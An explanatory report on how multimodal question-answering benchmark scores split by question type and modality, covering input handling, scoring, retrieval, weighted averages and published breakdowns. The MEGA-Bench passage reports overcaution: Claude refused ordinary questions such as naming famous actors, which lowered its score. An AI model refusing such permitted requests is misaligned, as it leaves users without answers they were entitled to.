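# Multimodal question-answering benchmarks split by question type and input modality, and what their averages hide

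## What it means to split a multimodal benchmark score

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text, and sometimes sound or video. Researchers test such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Developers usually publish one number, the aggregate score, which is the share of all the questions that the model got right. Splitting that score means sorting the questions into groups, or strata, and scoring each group separately. Researchers can sort by question type, meaning the kind of reasoning a question requires, such as finding a fact or working out a percentage. They can also sort by modality, the form the information takes, which can be running text, a table, an image (charts count as images) or speech.

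Sorting by modality is harder than it sounds, because information often changes form on its way from a document to the model.

### How text, images and tables reach the model

A language model processes a sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. An image has no words to look up, so most systems use extra components to process it before the language model does. Vo (2026) describes the common design in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*. A neural network called a visual encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and then adjusts each vector based on the others. These vectors are the image tokens. A projector then converts them into the format of the text vectors, and the system joins both kinds into a single sequence for the language model.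 *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out this step formally. Some models, including Fuyu, EVE and NEO, have no separate encoder and feed patches directly into the language model, according to *From Pixels to Words* (2026).

The number of image tokens limits how much detail reaches the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Google's open model Gemma 3. Gemma 3's encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. The system then averages neighbouring patches into a 16 by 16 grid, so the language model gets 256 tokens per image. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which in a scanned table could easily hold an entire number.

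Commercial models accept more image detail, but they also have limits. Anthropic's *Vision* guide for Claude counts one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. The system shrinks any image above a model's maximum. Newer Claude models receive a page scanned at 2,000 by 1,500 pixels at full size, but older ones receive it at 1,269 by 952. In the smaller version, a digit that was 12 pixels tall is under 8 pixels tall, and Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible. OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide describes a similar scheme with 32-pixel patches and a maximum number of patches per model. Google's *Media resolution* page lists levels of detail for Gemini 3 and 4, from about 280 tokens to about 2,240, that the person sending the image can choose from.

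Researchers can give a model a table as text or as an image. They can write the text with markup, such as vertical bars between the cells, or turn each row into words, as *MULTIMODALQA* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021) did with strings like "Row 1: year is 1957". Text gives the model every digit exactly, but the model has to work out from the markup which numbers belong under which heading. An image keeps the layout, but the model has to recognise the digits before it can use them.

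Whether a benchmark presents tables as images or as structured data changes what it tests. In *VT-Bench*, Jia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) object to benchmarks that render tables as images, because the reasoning then becomes almost entirely visual and the test no longer shows whether a model can combine a picture with a structured table. That seems right, but many real tables exist only as scans, and for someone who works with those, the image version is the relevant test.

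### One report, four questions

Take an invented company, Tarn Engineering, whose annual report has a page with three items on it. A paragraph of text tells how a fire in March 2025 closed the Pumps division's only factory for eleven weeks. Below it stands a table of revenue in millions of euros:

| Division | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 120 | 108 |
| Valves | 64 | 72 |
| Service | 40 | 50 |

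A bar chart at the bottom shows that Pumps had 400 staff at the end of 2025, Valves had 300 and Service had 250. The bars have no figures printed on them, so readers have to get the values from the axis.

Here are four questions on that page:

- For how many weeks did the fire close the factory? This is a lookup, and the answer (eleven) is in the paragraph.
- Did Valves or Service employ more people at the end of 2025? This is a comparison of two bars in the chart, and the answer is Valves.
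- By what percentage did Pumps revenue fall from 2024 to 2025? This is a calculation on two cells of the table: 12 ÷ 120, or 10%.
- How much revenue per employee did the division that had the fire bring in during 2025? The paragraph identifies the division, the table gives 108 million euros and the chart gives 400 people, which makes 270,000 euros each.

The revenue-per-employee question is cross-modal because nobody can answer it from the paragraph, the table or the chart alone. It is also multi-hop, meaning that it takes several steps, each of which uses the previous step's result or adds more evidence. The four questions fit into a grid with question types as rows and evidence modalities as columns.

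| Question type | Text | Table | Chart | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Weeks of closure | | | |
| Comparison | | | Valves or Service staff | |
| Calculation | | Fall in Pumps revenue | | Revenue per employee |

"Cross-modal" is a column in this grid, not a row. The revenue-per-employee question is a calculation, like the one about falling revenue, and differs from it only in where its evidence lies. A lookup can also be cross-modal, as in "What was the 2025 revenue of the division that had the fire?"

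Scores by question type pool everything in a row, and scores by modality pool everything in a column. Either can mislead if the cells are unevenly filled, and in the grid above they are about as uneven as they could be. Suppose a model gets the lookup right and the comparison wrong. It may be bad at comparing or bad at charts, but we can't tell which from these two questions because they differ in both row and column. Adding a lookup on the chart ("How many people did Valves employ?") would help, since it differs from the first lookup only in column.

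Question types are also less distinct than input modalities. Comparing two bars requires looking up both values, and calculating a percentage fall requires two lookups and a division. Benchmarks also define the question types differently, so "calculation" in one may not mean the same thing as "calculation" in another.

### Three things that go by the name of modality

The grid's columns record the evidence modality, the form in which the source holds the information needed to answer the question. Researchers also use "modality" for the form in which the model receives that information and for the place where the final answer appears. This report calls these the input modality and the answer location.

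In the cross-modal lookup above, which asks for the 2025 revenue of the division that had the fire, the evidence, the answer and the input can each have a different modality. The evidence is in the paragraph and the table, and the answer, 108 million euros, is in a table cell. If the model receives the page as a photograph, the input modality is image for both the paragraph and the table.

Input modality is the easiest of the three to overlook, because software often determines it without notifying the user. According to OpenAI's *File inputs* guide, the system extracts the text from a PDF, makes an image of every page, and passes both to the model. From a Word or PowerPoint file it extracts only the text, leaving out any embedded charts. From a spreadsheet it parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. The question about Valves and Service staff is therefore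 answerable if Tarn Engineering's page is uploaded as a PDF, but not as a Word file.

Length can matter as well as file type. In March 2026, Anthropic said that Claude's chat application processed both text and visuals in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text in longer ones. According to Anthropic's *PDF support* page, one way of using Claude through Amazon's cloud service extracts only plain text unless the customer turns on citations. Two teams could therefore run the same benchmark on the same model through different channels, with the model receiving the charts in one run and only the text in the other. A low score on chart questions in the text-only run would be at least partly due to the file handling.

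### The datasets that started the splitting

Two influential 2020 datasets built from Wikipedia are split by answer location, though the term means something different in each.

Hannan, Jain and Bansal (2020), in *ManyModalQA*, collected 10,190 questions: 2,873 on images, 3,789 on text and 3,528 on tables. Each comes with a simplified Wikipedia page that contains at least two of the three. They wanted the difficulty to lie in choosing where to look, so they paid online workers to fool an imaginary question-answering robot with questions that did not give away the modality. For example, the answer to "How many seats are in the state council?" could plausibly be in a paragraph or a table. No question needs a combination of sources. Hannan and colleagues had tried asking for questions that did, but the workers could hardly write them. Evidence modality and answer location therefore coincide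 for most of these questions, although an answer may also appear in a modality other than the one for which the worker wrote the question.

*HybridQA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2020) has no images and requires every question to combine a table with text. Workers looked at a Wikipedia table and passages from the articles its cells link to, then wrote questions that need both. They produced about 70,000 questions on 13,000 tables. Five graduate students reviewed the submissions and rejected what the paper calls "fake" hybrid questions, which seem to need both sources but can be answered from one. For example, "When was the runner who carried Burma's flag at the 2012 Olympics born?" seems to need the table of flag bearers, but only one of the bearers was a runner, so his biography is enough.

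Every HybridQA question is meant to be cross-modal, but the published scores are split into "in-table" and "in-passage" questions based only on where the answer string appears. It appears in a passage for 56% of the questions, in a table cell for 42%, and in neither for the roughly 1% that need a computation. The split doesn't reflect the path to the answer. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the most common pattern, at 35%, starts from a passage, crosses the table and ends in a different passage. The in-passage score is therefore not a measure of how well a system handles text alone, since those questions need the table too.

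A year later MultiModalQA brought images into the combination and built its questions from templates that name the modality of every step.

### How a benchmark marks an answer

Accuracy is the share of answers marked right, but this definition doesn't specify who or what marks them. Marking multiple-choice questions is simple, though guessing raises accuracy more in some strata than in others. Guessing gets the Valves-or-Service question right half the time but is unlikely to produce the correct revenue per employee.

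For free answers the strictest rule is exact match, which gives a point only if the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer, usually after a program has removed capitals, punctuation and articles. F1 is more lenient and gives credit for partial overlap. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and

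F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the reference is "eleven weeks" and the model answers "about eleven weeks", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8, while the exact-match score is 0.

Word overlap is a poor way to score numerical answers. If the reference is "270,000 euros", a model that answers "€270,000" is correct but gets zero on both measures because it shares no word with the reference. A model that answers "280,000 euros" is wrong but gets an F1 of 0.5 for the word "euros". Some scoring programs have special rules for numbers. Where they don't, word overlap distorts scores in the calculation row of the grid more than in the lookup row.

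The choice of measure can move a score by several points for the same answers. When Talmor and colleagues tested people on MultiModalQA, the answers scored 86.2 by exact match and 91.2 by F1, and a check by hand found 94.5% of them right. Hannan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by allowing only one-word answers, but they marked people's answers by hand and models' answers by exact match, which makes the human and model scores a little hard to compare.

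Many newer benchmarks use another language model as the grader. It receives the question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and returns a verdict. It can accept "€270,000" or "a bit over a quarter of a million" (if its instructions allow rounding), and it can mark explanations and summaries, for which string matching does not work. But the grader also makes mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them to be spread evenly over the grid. Checking one number against another is easy, while checking whether an explanation of falling revenue agrees with a reference explanation requires judgement. Part of a difference in scores between two question types may therefore come from the grader.

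### Retrieval

So far the model has been given the right page. In practice the evidence may be in a 200-page report or a collection of thousands of documents. In that case, a retrieval system first selects some pages or passages and gives only those to the model. It scores every candidate against the question, either by the words they share, with rare words counting for more, or by turning both into vectors and measuring how close they are. Gold evidence means the pages or passages that annotators have marked as containing the answer, and retrieval succeeds when the selection includes the gold evidence.

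HybridQA supplies the right table and its linked passages with each question. In its successor, OTT-QA, a system has to find them among 400,000 tables and 5 million passages, as *Multi-Row, Multi-Span Distant Supervision For Table+Text Question* (2021) describes. An OTT-QA score therefore measures searching and reading together.

Retrieval can produce score differences between strata that have nothing to do with reading. Suppose Tarn Engineering's paragraph, table and chart are on three separate pages of a long report. The retrieval system finds any given page 80% of the time, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time once it has everything it needs. Ignoring lucky guesses, accuracy on questions that need one page is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The revenue-per-employee question needs all three pages. If the searches succeed or fail independently, accuracy on questions like it is 0.8 × 0.8 ×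 0.8 × 0.9, or about 46%. The cross-modal score is 26 points lower even though the model is as good at combining evidence as it is at reading a single page.

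## The arithmetic of averages

The larger the share of cross-modal questions in a benchmark, the more a shortfall on them lowers the published score. With the Tarn Engineering accuracies of 72% for one-page questions and 46% for three-page ones, the aggregate is 69.4% if a tenth of the questions need three pages. If half of them do, the same model and retrieval system score 59%.

An aggregate is a weighted mean. If a benchmark has k strata, and stratum i has a share wᵢ of the questions and a score sᵢ, then

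A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where the shares add up to 1. The scores depend on the model, but the people who build the benchmark choose the shares.

### MultiModalQA worked through

MultiModalQA's 2021 systems are obsolete, but the benchmark is a good case to calculate by hand because Talmor and colleagues published both the share of questions in each split and the scores on it. They started from Wikipedia tables of 10 to 25 rows, linked each to images and paragraphs, and collected questions that need only one modality. A program then joined these questions with three operations. Compose puts one question inside another, so that "Where was Barack Obama born?" becomes "Where was the 44th president of the USA born?" Intersect joins two questions that each have a list of answers into one about the answers common to both lists. Compare joins two questions with one answer each into one about,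 for example, which answer has the earlier date in the table. Of the 16 templates, 12 use these operations to combine modalities, and the other four cover text, tables, single images and lists of images on their own. Online workers reworded the program's stilted output to produce 29,918 questions.

Cross-modal questions make up 34.6% of the training set, but Talmor and colleagues raised the share to 40.1% in the development and test sets because multimodality was their main interest. Their mix of questions, as they acknowledge, doesn't come from a natural source, so the 40.1% isn't an estimate of how often people ask cross-modal questions.

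They compared two systems of their own. AutoRouting predicts which modality holds the answer and sends the question to a model for that modality alone. ImplicitDecomp predicts the template and can take two steps, passing the first step's answer on to the second. These are the F1 scores on the test set, with people's scores for comparison:

| | Single-modality | Multi-modality | All |
|---|---|---|---|
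| AutoRouting | 57.1 | 38.2 | 49.5 |
| ImplicitDecomp | 58.8 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| People | 92.5 | 90.1 | 91.2 |

The 40.1% share reproduces both systems' totals:

- AutoRouting: 0.599 × 57.1 + 0.401 × 38.2 = 49.5
- ImplicitDecomp: 0.599 × 58.8 + 0.401 × 51.7 = 55.95, which matches the published 55.9 apart from rounding

ImplicitDecomp was built to improve on multi-modality questions, where it scores 13.5 points higher. The overall difference is only 6.4 points, because 59.9% of the weight is on questions where the two systems differ by 1.7 points. With the training set's mix of questions, the overall difference would be 5.8 points.

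An overall lead can also come from single-modality questions. *MMAPG* (2025) describes a later method with the highest overall F1 in its comparison on MultiModalQA. That method leads on single-modality questions but is slightly behind fine-tuned models on multimodal ones, so someone who used overall F1 to choose a method for multimodal questions would have picked a slightly weaker one.

People score only 2.4 points lower on cross-modal questions than on single-modality ones, compared with drops of 18.9 for AutoRouting and 7.1 for ImplicitDecomp. This suggests that combining modalities is not much harder in itself for a reader who can handle all of them, at least on these questions. The evidence is thin, since nine experts answered 145 questions between them. The split also doesn't separate one-step questions from multi-step ones. Of the development and test questions, 62.3% are compositional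 and only 40.1% are cross-modal, so over a third of the single-modality questions also take several steps.

The human total has a small oddity. With a 40.1% share it should be 91.5, not 91.2. Rearranging the formula for two strata gives the share that a published total implies:

multi-modality share = (single − all) ÷ (single − multi).

For people this is 1.3 ÷ 2.4, or about 54%, and the exact-match scores give 55%. The experts apparently answered a sample with more cross-modal questions than the test set has. The different mix barely changes their average, because they did about equally well on both kinds. AutoRouting's total would fall from 49.5 to 46.9 on the same mix.

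### How low a stratum can fall

Often a developer publishes only the total. The formula then still limits how badly the model can have done on a stratum. Suppose the stratum has share w and score s, and the average score on everything else is r. Then A = ws + (1 − w)r. The lowest possible s goes with the highest possible r, which is 1, so

s ≥ max(0, (A − (1 − w)) ÷ w).

Counting errors shows how low the score on a stratum can be for a given average. A model that averages 90% on 100 questions gets 10 wrong. If a stratum has 10 of those questions, all the errors could be there, and the score on it could be 0%. If it has 25, the model must have got at least 15 of them right, so the score on it is at least 60%.

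| Stratum's share of questions | Lowest score if the average is 80% | If it is 90% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Hence even a 95% average is compatible with complete failure on a twentieth of the questions.

*Rethinking Information Synthesis in Multimodal Question Answering A Multi-Agent Perspective* (Anvekar, Rajput and colleagues, 2025) lists MultiModalQA scores for a series of systems. The best total is 75.5%, from a fine-tuned model called UniMMQA, but the list doesn't split that score between single-modal and cross-modal questions. Cross-modal questions make up 40.1% of the set, so judging from the total alone, UniMMQA's score on them could be anywhere from 39% to 100%.

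Such extremes are unlikely because they require a perfect score on one side of the split, and errors in test sets make perfect scores rare even for very good models. Anvekar and colleagues, for example, found typos and outdated facts among MultiModalQA's reference answers. If no model exceeds 95% on nine tenths of the questions, a model with a 90% average must score at least 45% on the other tenth, instead of 0%. The 45% bound depends on this assumption about the model, unlike the 0% bound, which follows from arithmetic alone.

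Actual differences can still be wide. When Anvekar and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, to reason step by step on MultiModalQA, it scored 64.6% overall, 84.6% on table questions and 33.2% on image questions. Its image score was lower than its score on any combination of modalities, including tables with images (53.8%) and text with images (56.0%). A split into single-modality and multi-modality questions would not show this, because it groups image questions with text and table questions. Each stratum's score is itself an average, so the same bound applies to the scores within it.

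### Simpson's paradox

One model can beat another in every stratum and still have the lower overall score. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of patients died in Italy than in China overall, but within every age group the share was higher in China.

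Suppose model A answers 100 text questions and 100 table questions on a benchmark. Model B answers the same text questions but only 20 of the table questions, perhaps because the evaluators left out questions whose tables were too long for it.

| | Text | Table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Model B | 85 of 100 (85%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 94 of 120 (78%) |

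Model A scores five points higher than model B on both text and table questions, but its total is eight points lower. This is because table questions, which are harder for both models, make up half of A's test and only a sixth of B's. If the two question types were weighted equally, B would score 65% and A would still score 70%.

If both models answer the same questions, and each question counts equally, this can't happen. The shares are then the same for both, and A's lead in the total is

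w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' scores in stratum i. If A is ahead in every stratum, every term is positive and so is the sum. A reversal therefore requires the models to have different question mixes.

Different mixes of questions are not enough on their own to reverse a ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains. A model's total always lies between its lowest and highest stratum scores, so if A's worst stratum score is above B's best, no mix can put B ahead. In the example the ranges overlap, because A's 50% on tables is below B's 85% on text.

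A benchmark's mix of questions can change without anyone intending it. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), researchers rewrote benchmark prompts in different writing styles. Some prompts yielded no usable rewrite, and how often this happened depended on their difficulty, so the rewritten set could easily have had too many easy questions. To correct for this, they grouped the original prompts by difficulty, measured by the average performance of all the models, and gave each group the weight it had in the original benchmark. Statisticians call this post-stratification.

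Published comparisons sometimes have the same problem. The MultiModalQA scores listed by Anvekar and colleagues include two systems, PERQA and Solar, that both score 69.7% on single-modality questions. Solar scores slightly higher on multi-modality questions, at 55.5% against 54.7%, but its total is lower, at 59.8% against 62.8%. The formula for the implied share gives 46% multi-modality questions for PERQA and 70% for Solar, which can't both be right for the same test. One of the figures may be a copying error, or the totals may come from different sets of questions, but we can't tell which from the list alone.

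The same list puts the AETGA system ahead of UniRaG, 68.8% to 67.4%, but the implied shares are 20% for AETGA and 46% for UniRaG. If both had the benchmark's 40.1%, UniRaG would lead by about 0.2 points. Readers can make this check wherever a table gives two strata and a total, and it seems worth doing before taking a small lead seriously.

The rule that a reversal needs different mixes assumes that the total is a mean of scores for single questions. Some measures are instead calculated from the pooled test set. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) points out that a model with a higher mean score per question can do worse on such a measure.

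When F1 is computed from word counts pooled across questions, each question's weight depends partly on the length of the model's own answer. F1 equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of answer and reference. Suppose two questions each have a ten-word reference. Model A answers the first with ten words, nine of them correct, for an F1 of 0.90, and the second with 30 words that include all ten correct ones, for an F1 of 0.50. Model B answers the first with eight words and the second with three, all correct, for F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.46. A scores higher on both questions, but pooled F1 is 38 ÷ 60 = 0.63 for A and 22 ÷ 31 = 0.71 for B, because A's long answer adds weight to the question on which A did badly.

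### Choosing a summary

A full table of stratum scores contains more information than any single number computed from it, but people comparing models usually want a single number. The main options are the plain average, the macro-average (the unweighted mean of the stratum scores), the worst stratum's score, and an average reweighted to the user's mix of questions.

Different averages can rank the same models differently. Jia and colleagues tested several newer models on MultiModalQA in 2026, giving them the tables as text and scoring answers by exact match. The top rows below show their results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct and Pixtral 12B. The macro-averages and the last two rows, which represent two invented users, are recalculations. The accountant asks 60% table questions, 20% text questions and 20% multi-hop questions. The picture archivist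 asks 50% questions on lists of images, 20% on single images and 10% of each remaining kind.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | Pixtral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 79.2 | 66.9 | 70.2 |
| Text | 74.7 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Single image | 64.5 | 47.8 | 42.2 |
| List of images | 35.1 | 24.1 | 14.2 |
| Multi-hop | 72.3 | 41.7 | 41.6 |
| Reported average | 70.9 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| Macro-average | 65.2 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
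| Accountant's mix | 76.9 | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| Archivist's mix | 53.1 | 39.5 | 34.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash is best in every row, so it wins under any weights. Pixtral leads Qwen by only 0.4 points on the reported average, but Qwen has the better macro-average and the better worst-stratum score. The accountant should prefer Pixtral and the archivist should prefer Qwen, but neither could tell from the reported average how much the choice matters.

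The plain average is the natural choice if the benchmark's questions resemble the ones users will ask, but the MultiModalQA paper says its questions don't. Small categories also hardly affect the plain average. The rarest of the 16 templates accounts for 0.2% of the questions, so failing every question from that template lowers the average by 0.2 points.

The macro-average stops large strata from dominating, and it is common outside multimodal testing. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), the language benchmarks GLUE and BIG-bench both average over tasks in roughly this way. But equal weighting is also a choice, and its effect depends on how the strata are defined. Jia and colleagues' breakdown has two rows for images, which together get two fifths of the weight in a macro-average. Averaging those two rows into a single image score first raises Gemini 3 Flash's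 macro-average from 65.2 to 69.0, even though its answers are the same. A stratum with a handful of questions also counts as much as one with thousands, so chance has more influence on the result.

The worst stratum's score is useful when a failure in any stratum would be serious. For Gemini 3 Flash it is 35.1, about half the reported average. But it doesn't describe performance on the other strata, and it tends to fall as the strata get smaller and more numerous, because the lowest of many noisy scores is likely to be low partly by chance.

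Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose printing another number beside the average, which they call Harmony. It measures how evenly performance spreads over a benchmark's strata. Each stratum gets a mass

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ exp(−((sᵢ − A) ÷ b)²),

which shrinks quickly as the stratum's score moves away from the aggregate, at a rate set by b. Harmony is the entropy of these masses, scaled so that it is 1 when all the masses are equal and near 0 when one stratum has almost everything. On 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, all text-based, they removed questions that were too similar to others, cutting most from the benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, stayed fairly stable. On the biomedical benchmark PubMedQA it shifted substantially. So the choice of mix matters a great deal for some benchmarks and little for others.

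Harmony is hard to interpret because it depends directly on each stratum's share of the benchmark. If two strata make up 90% and 10% of a benchmark, Harmony is only 0.47 even when the model scores exactly the same on both and the average describes both perfectly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting Harmony alongside the breakdown, not instead of it.

Reweighting needs no new test runs, only the stratum scores and a set of weights. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) corrects errors in a puzzle benchmark, which slightly changes the mix of puzzles, and then reweights the old results to compare them with new ones. It averages the recorded accuracies for every puzzle family except crosswords, weighting each family by its number of tasks in the corrected version. The paper describes the comparison as approximate because the old runs used the uncorrected tasks.

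To reflect a user's own mix of questions, Gans suggests taking the weights from usage logs and giving more weight to areas where errors are more serious. Developers could publish reweighted scores for a few typical settings, such as office work, next to the mean and some measure of the worst areas. Gans also argues that equal-weight averages are systematically too optimistic, because in Gans's model the areas where an AI system is least reliable are also the largest, so users run into them more often than the average implies. Whether larger areas really are less reliable is an empirical matter, and the assumption could easily be false for document questions. Someone who mostly looks up facts in plain text would find a multimodal macro-average too pessimistic.

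Reweighting corrects only for how many questions of each kind a user asks. It assumes that the user's questions within each stratum are like the benchmark's. MultiModalQA's tables have 10 to 25 rows. If the accountant's tables have 300, the 76.9 in the table above is probably too high, and changing the weights won't correct it.

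## Breakdowns of published benchmarks by question type and evidence source

Most of what researchers know about where multimodal models are weak comes from breakdowns of benchmark scores. These breakdowns sort existing questions into groups, so a group with a low score may differ from the others in more than the property that defines it.

### Comparisons and tables in scientific papers

*BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) contains 11,857 questions on 262 computer-science papers. Most need several pieces of evidence, often from different pages. A language model wrote the questions, which then had to pass fixed rules and a second round of model checks. Causal questions ask why something is so, comparative questions compare things, mainly by their numbers, and abstractive questions ask for a summary that draws on the whole paper. Another model, Qwen-Plus, graded the answers from 0 to 5.

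| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4.77 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 3.66 |
| Abstractive | 4.23 | 3.85 | 4.48 | 2.68 |
| Comparative | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.59 | 2.87 |
| Mainly text evidence | 4.63 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Mainly figure evidence | 4.54 | 4.07 | 4.36 | 3.68 |
| Mainly table evidence | 4.10 | 3.37 | 3.82 | 3.49 |

Comparative questions are the hardest type for every model except Qwen. Tables are the hardest evidence source for all four models, though for Qwen the difference from text is negligible. ChatGPT does almost as well on figures as on text, which is perhaps surprising because it has to read figures from pixels.

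The number of hops makes little difference. ChatGPT scores about 4.42 on both two-hop questions and those with three or more hops. All four models do worst on the few one-hop questions, but a multi-hop benchmark isn't supposed to contain these, so some may be bad questions. The position of the evidence matters more. ChatGPT's score falls from 4.69 when all the evidence is on the first two pages to 3.88 when the furthest piece is on pages 11 to 20.

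The low scores on comparisons and on tables may largely be one finding, because the numbers that people compare in a scientific paper are often in its tables. Xiang and colleagues don't publish scores for each combination of question type and evidence source, but their counts allow a rough check. Of the questions ChatGPT answered, 1,908 are comparative and about 3,740 rest mainly on a table. If every comparative question were a table question, and a question's type alone determined its score, table questions would average about 4.13 and all others 4.58. The published scores are 4.10 for tables and 4.57 for text and figures together.

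That close match means the published scores are compatible with tables being hardly any harder than text for questions of the same type. It doesn't prove the supposition, which can't be entirely true because one of the paper's examples compares two values in a figure.

### Unequal question counts in BRIDGE

The four models did not answer the same questions. These are the numbers behind the scores by type:

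| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 5,065 | 4,183 | 741 | 5,483 |
| Abstractive | 2,766 | 2,258 | 538 | 162 |
| Comparative | 1,908 | 1,579 | 418 | 102 |

Causal questions, the easiest type for most of the models, make up 95% of Qwen's total and 52% of ChatGPT's. Weighting Qwen's three scores by its own counts and then by ChatGPT's gives:

- Qwen's mix: (5,483 × 3.658 + 162 × 2.682 + 102 × 2.874) ÷ 5,747 = 3.62
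- ChatGPT's mix: (5,065 × 3.658 + 2,766 × 2.682 + 1,908 × 2.874) ÷ 9,739 = 3.23

The 3.23 for Qwen is recalculated and does not appear in the paper. The same method gives ChatGPT 4.40 on its own mix, so its lead over Qwen grows from 0.8 to 1.2 points when both are scored on that mix.

One weakness of the recalculation is that Qwen's 3.62 combines results from two prompting methods. Xiang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting each model (asking directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and asking it to reflect), but they report only the best result for each question type. Qwen did best with step-by-step reasoning on causal and abstractive questions and with reflection on comparative ones. This probably matters little, because Qwen's overall scores under the three prompts differ by at most 0.12.

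The missing answers are a bigger problem because reweighting assumes that Qwen's 102 comparative answers are typical of those it would have given to all 1,908 questions. If the questions without usable answers were mostly hard ones, even 3.23 is too high. Gemma's 4.48 on abstractive questions is open to the same doubt. It is the best score in that row, but it is based on 538 questions, while ChatGPT's is based on 2,766. Gemma may be better at summarising papers, or the questions it answered may have been easier.

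### Nearly equal totals, different strengths

Some of the clearest results from breakdowns concern pairs of models with nearly equal averages. An early case is *MEGA-Bench* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), for which 16 annotators assembled 505 tasks with about 8,200 examples, from reading app screens to solving mazes. The 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 54.27 and 54.21 respectively on the overall score, which gives every task equal weight. Claude was better at planning and mathematics, while GPT-4o was better at extracting information and at questions that need outside knowledge. Part of Claude's deficit on knowledge questions came from refusing to answer, for example when asked to name famous actors, so its score on them reflected its refusal policy as well as its knowledge.

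The tie depended on a scoring choice. For the 440 tasks that a program can mark, the overall score uses the better of two runs, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score by 3.4 points and GPT-4o's by 0.6. If the overall score had used the runs without it, Claude would have scored 51.3 and GPT-4o 53.7.

*WikiMixQA* (Foroutan, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) found a larger contrast on a narrower test. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia pages, and each question requires two tables, two charts or one of each. The scores below are percentages from runs in which the models received exactly the tables and charts they needed.

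| | Two charts | Two tables | One of each | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.7 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 54.7 | 77.4 | 69.6 | 69.5 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro are less than two points apart overall. GPT-4o leads by almost 17 points on charts, and Gemini leads by almost 6 on tables. Nearly half of the questions each involve two tables, which keeps Gemini's total close to GPT-4o's.

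Every question here has four options and needs two sources, so answer format and number of sources can't explain the differences between columns. That makes this a better comparison than most. But GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote the questions and decided which images counted as charts. The benchmark may therefore be missing charts that OpenAI's models read badly, which could have helped GPT-4o.

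The mixed column is the cross-modal one, and its scores show no sign that combining a table with a chart adds difficulty. If it did, the mixed scores should fall below the midpoint of the other two columns. Gemini's mixed score is 69.6, against a midpoint of 66.0, and Claude's is 70.4, against 70.0.

When scores are split by topic, the effect of topic is hard to separate from the effect of evidence type. All the commercial models score lowest on economic questions, and Foroutan and colleagues suggest that this is because many of those questions involve bar and line charts. That is plausible for Gemini, but GPT-4o does as well on charts as on tables and still falls to 58.3% on economics, so the number of charts can't fully explain its low score.

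Two newer models show a similar pattern. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on an AI course for questions that people find easy and chatbots got wrong. GPT-5.5 scores 84.0% on the questions without images and 58.7% on those with images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 83.3% and 66.9%. Only 43 questions have images, and both models' scores on them have standard errors of more than six points, so Gemini's lead there could be chance. The drops of 25 and 16 points are harder to put down to chance, but the images may not be the only cause, because many of the image questions involve counting, whereas many of the text questions are about logic or the letters in a word.

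### Statistical questions in a large collection

*MultiHaystack* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 747 questions, each with one correct source item that must first be found among 46,260 images, videos and documents. GPT-5 answered 51.4% of the questions correctly when given five items per question picked by a retrieval system called E5-V. The table splits that figure into the paper's six question types.

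| Question type | Number of questions | Right item among the five | GPT-5 correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (dates, affiliations) | 285 | 64.2% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Visual layout | 33 | 66.7% | 57.6% | 54.5% |
| Text or symbols in context | 30 | 43.3% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Order of events in a video | 44 | 70.5% | 52.3% | 56.8% |
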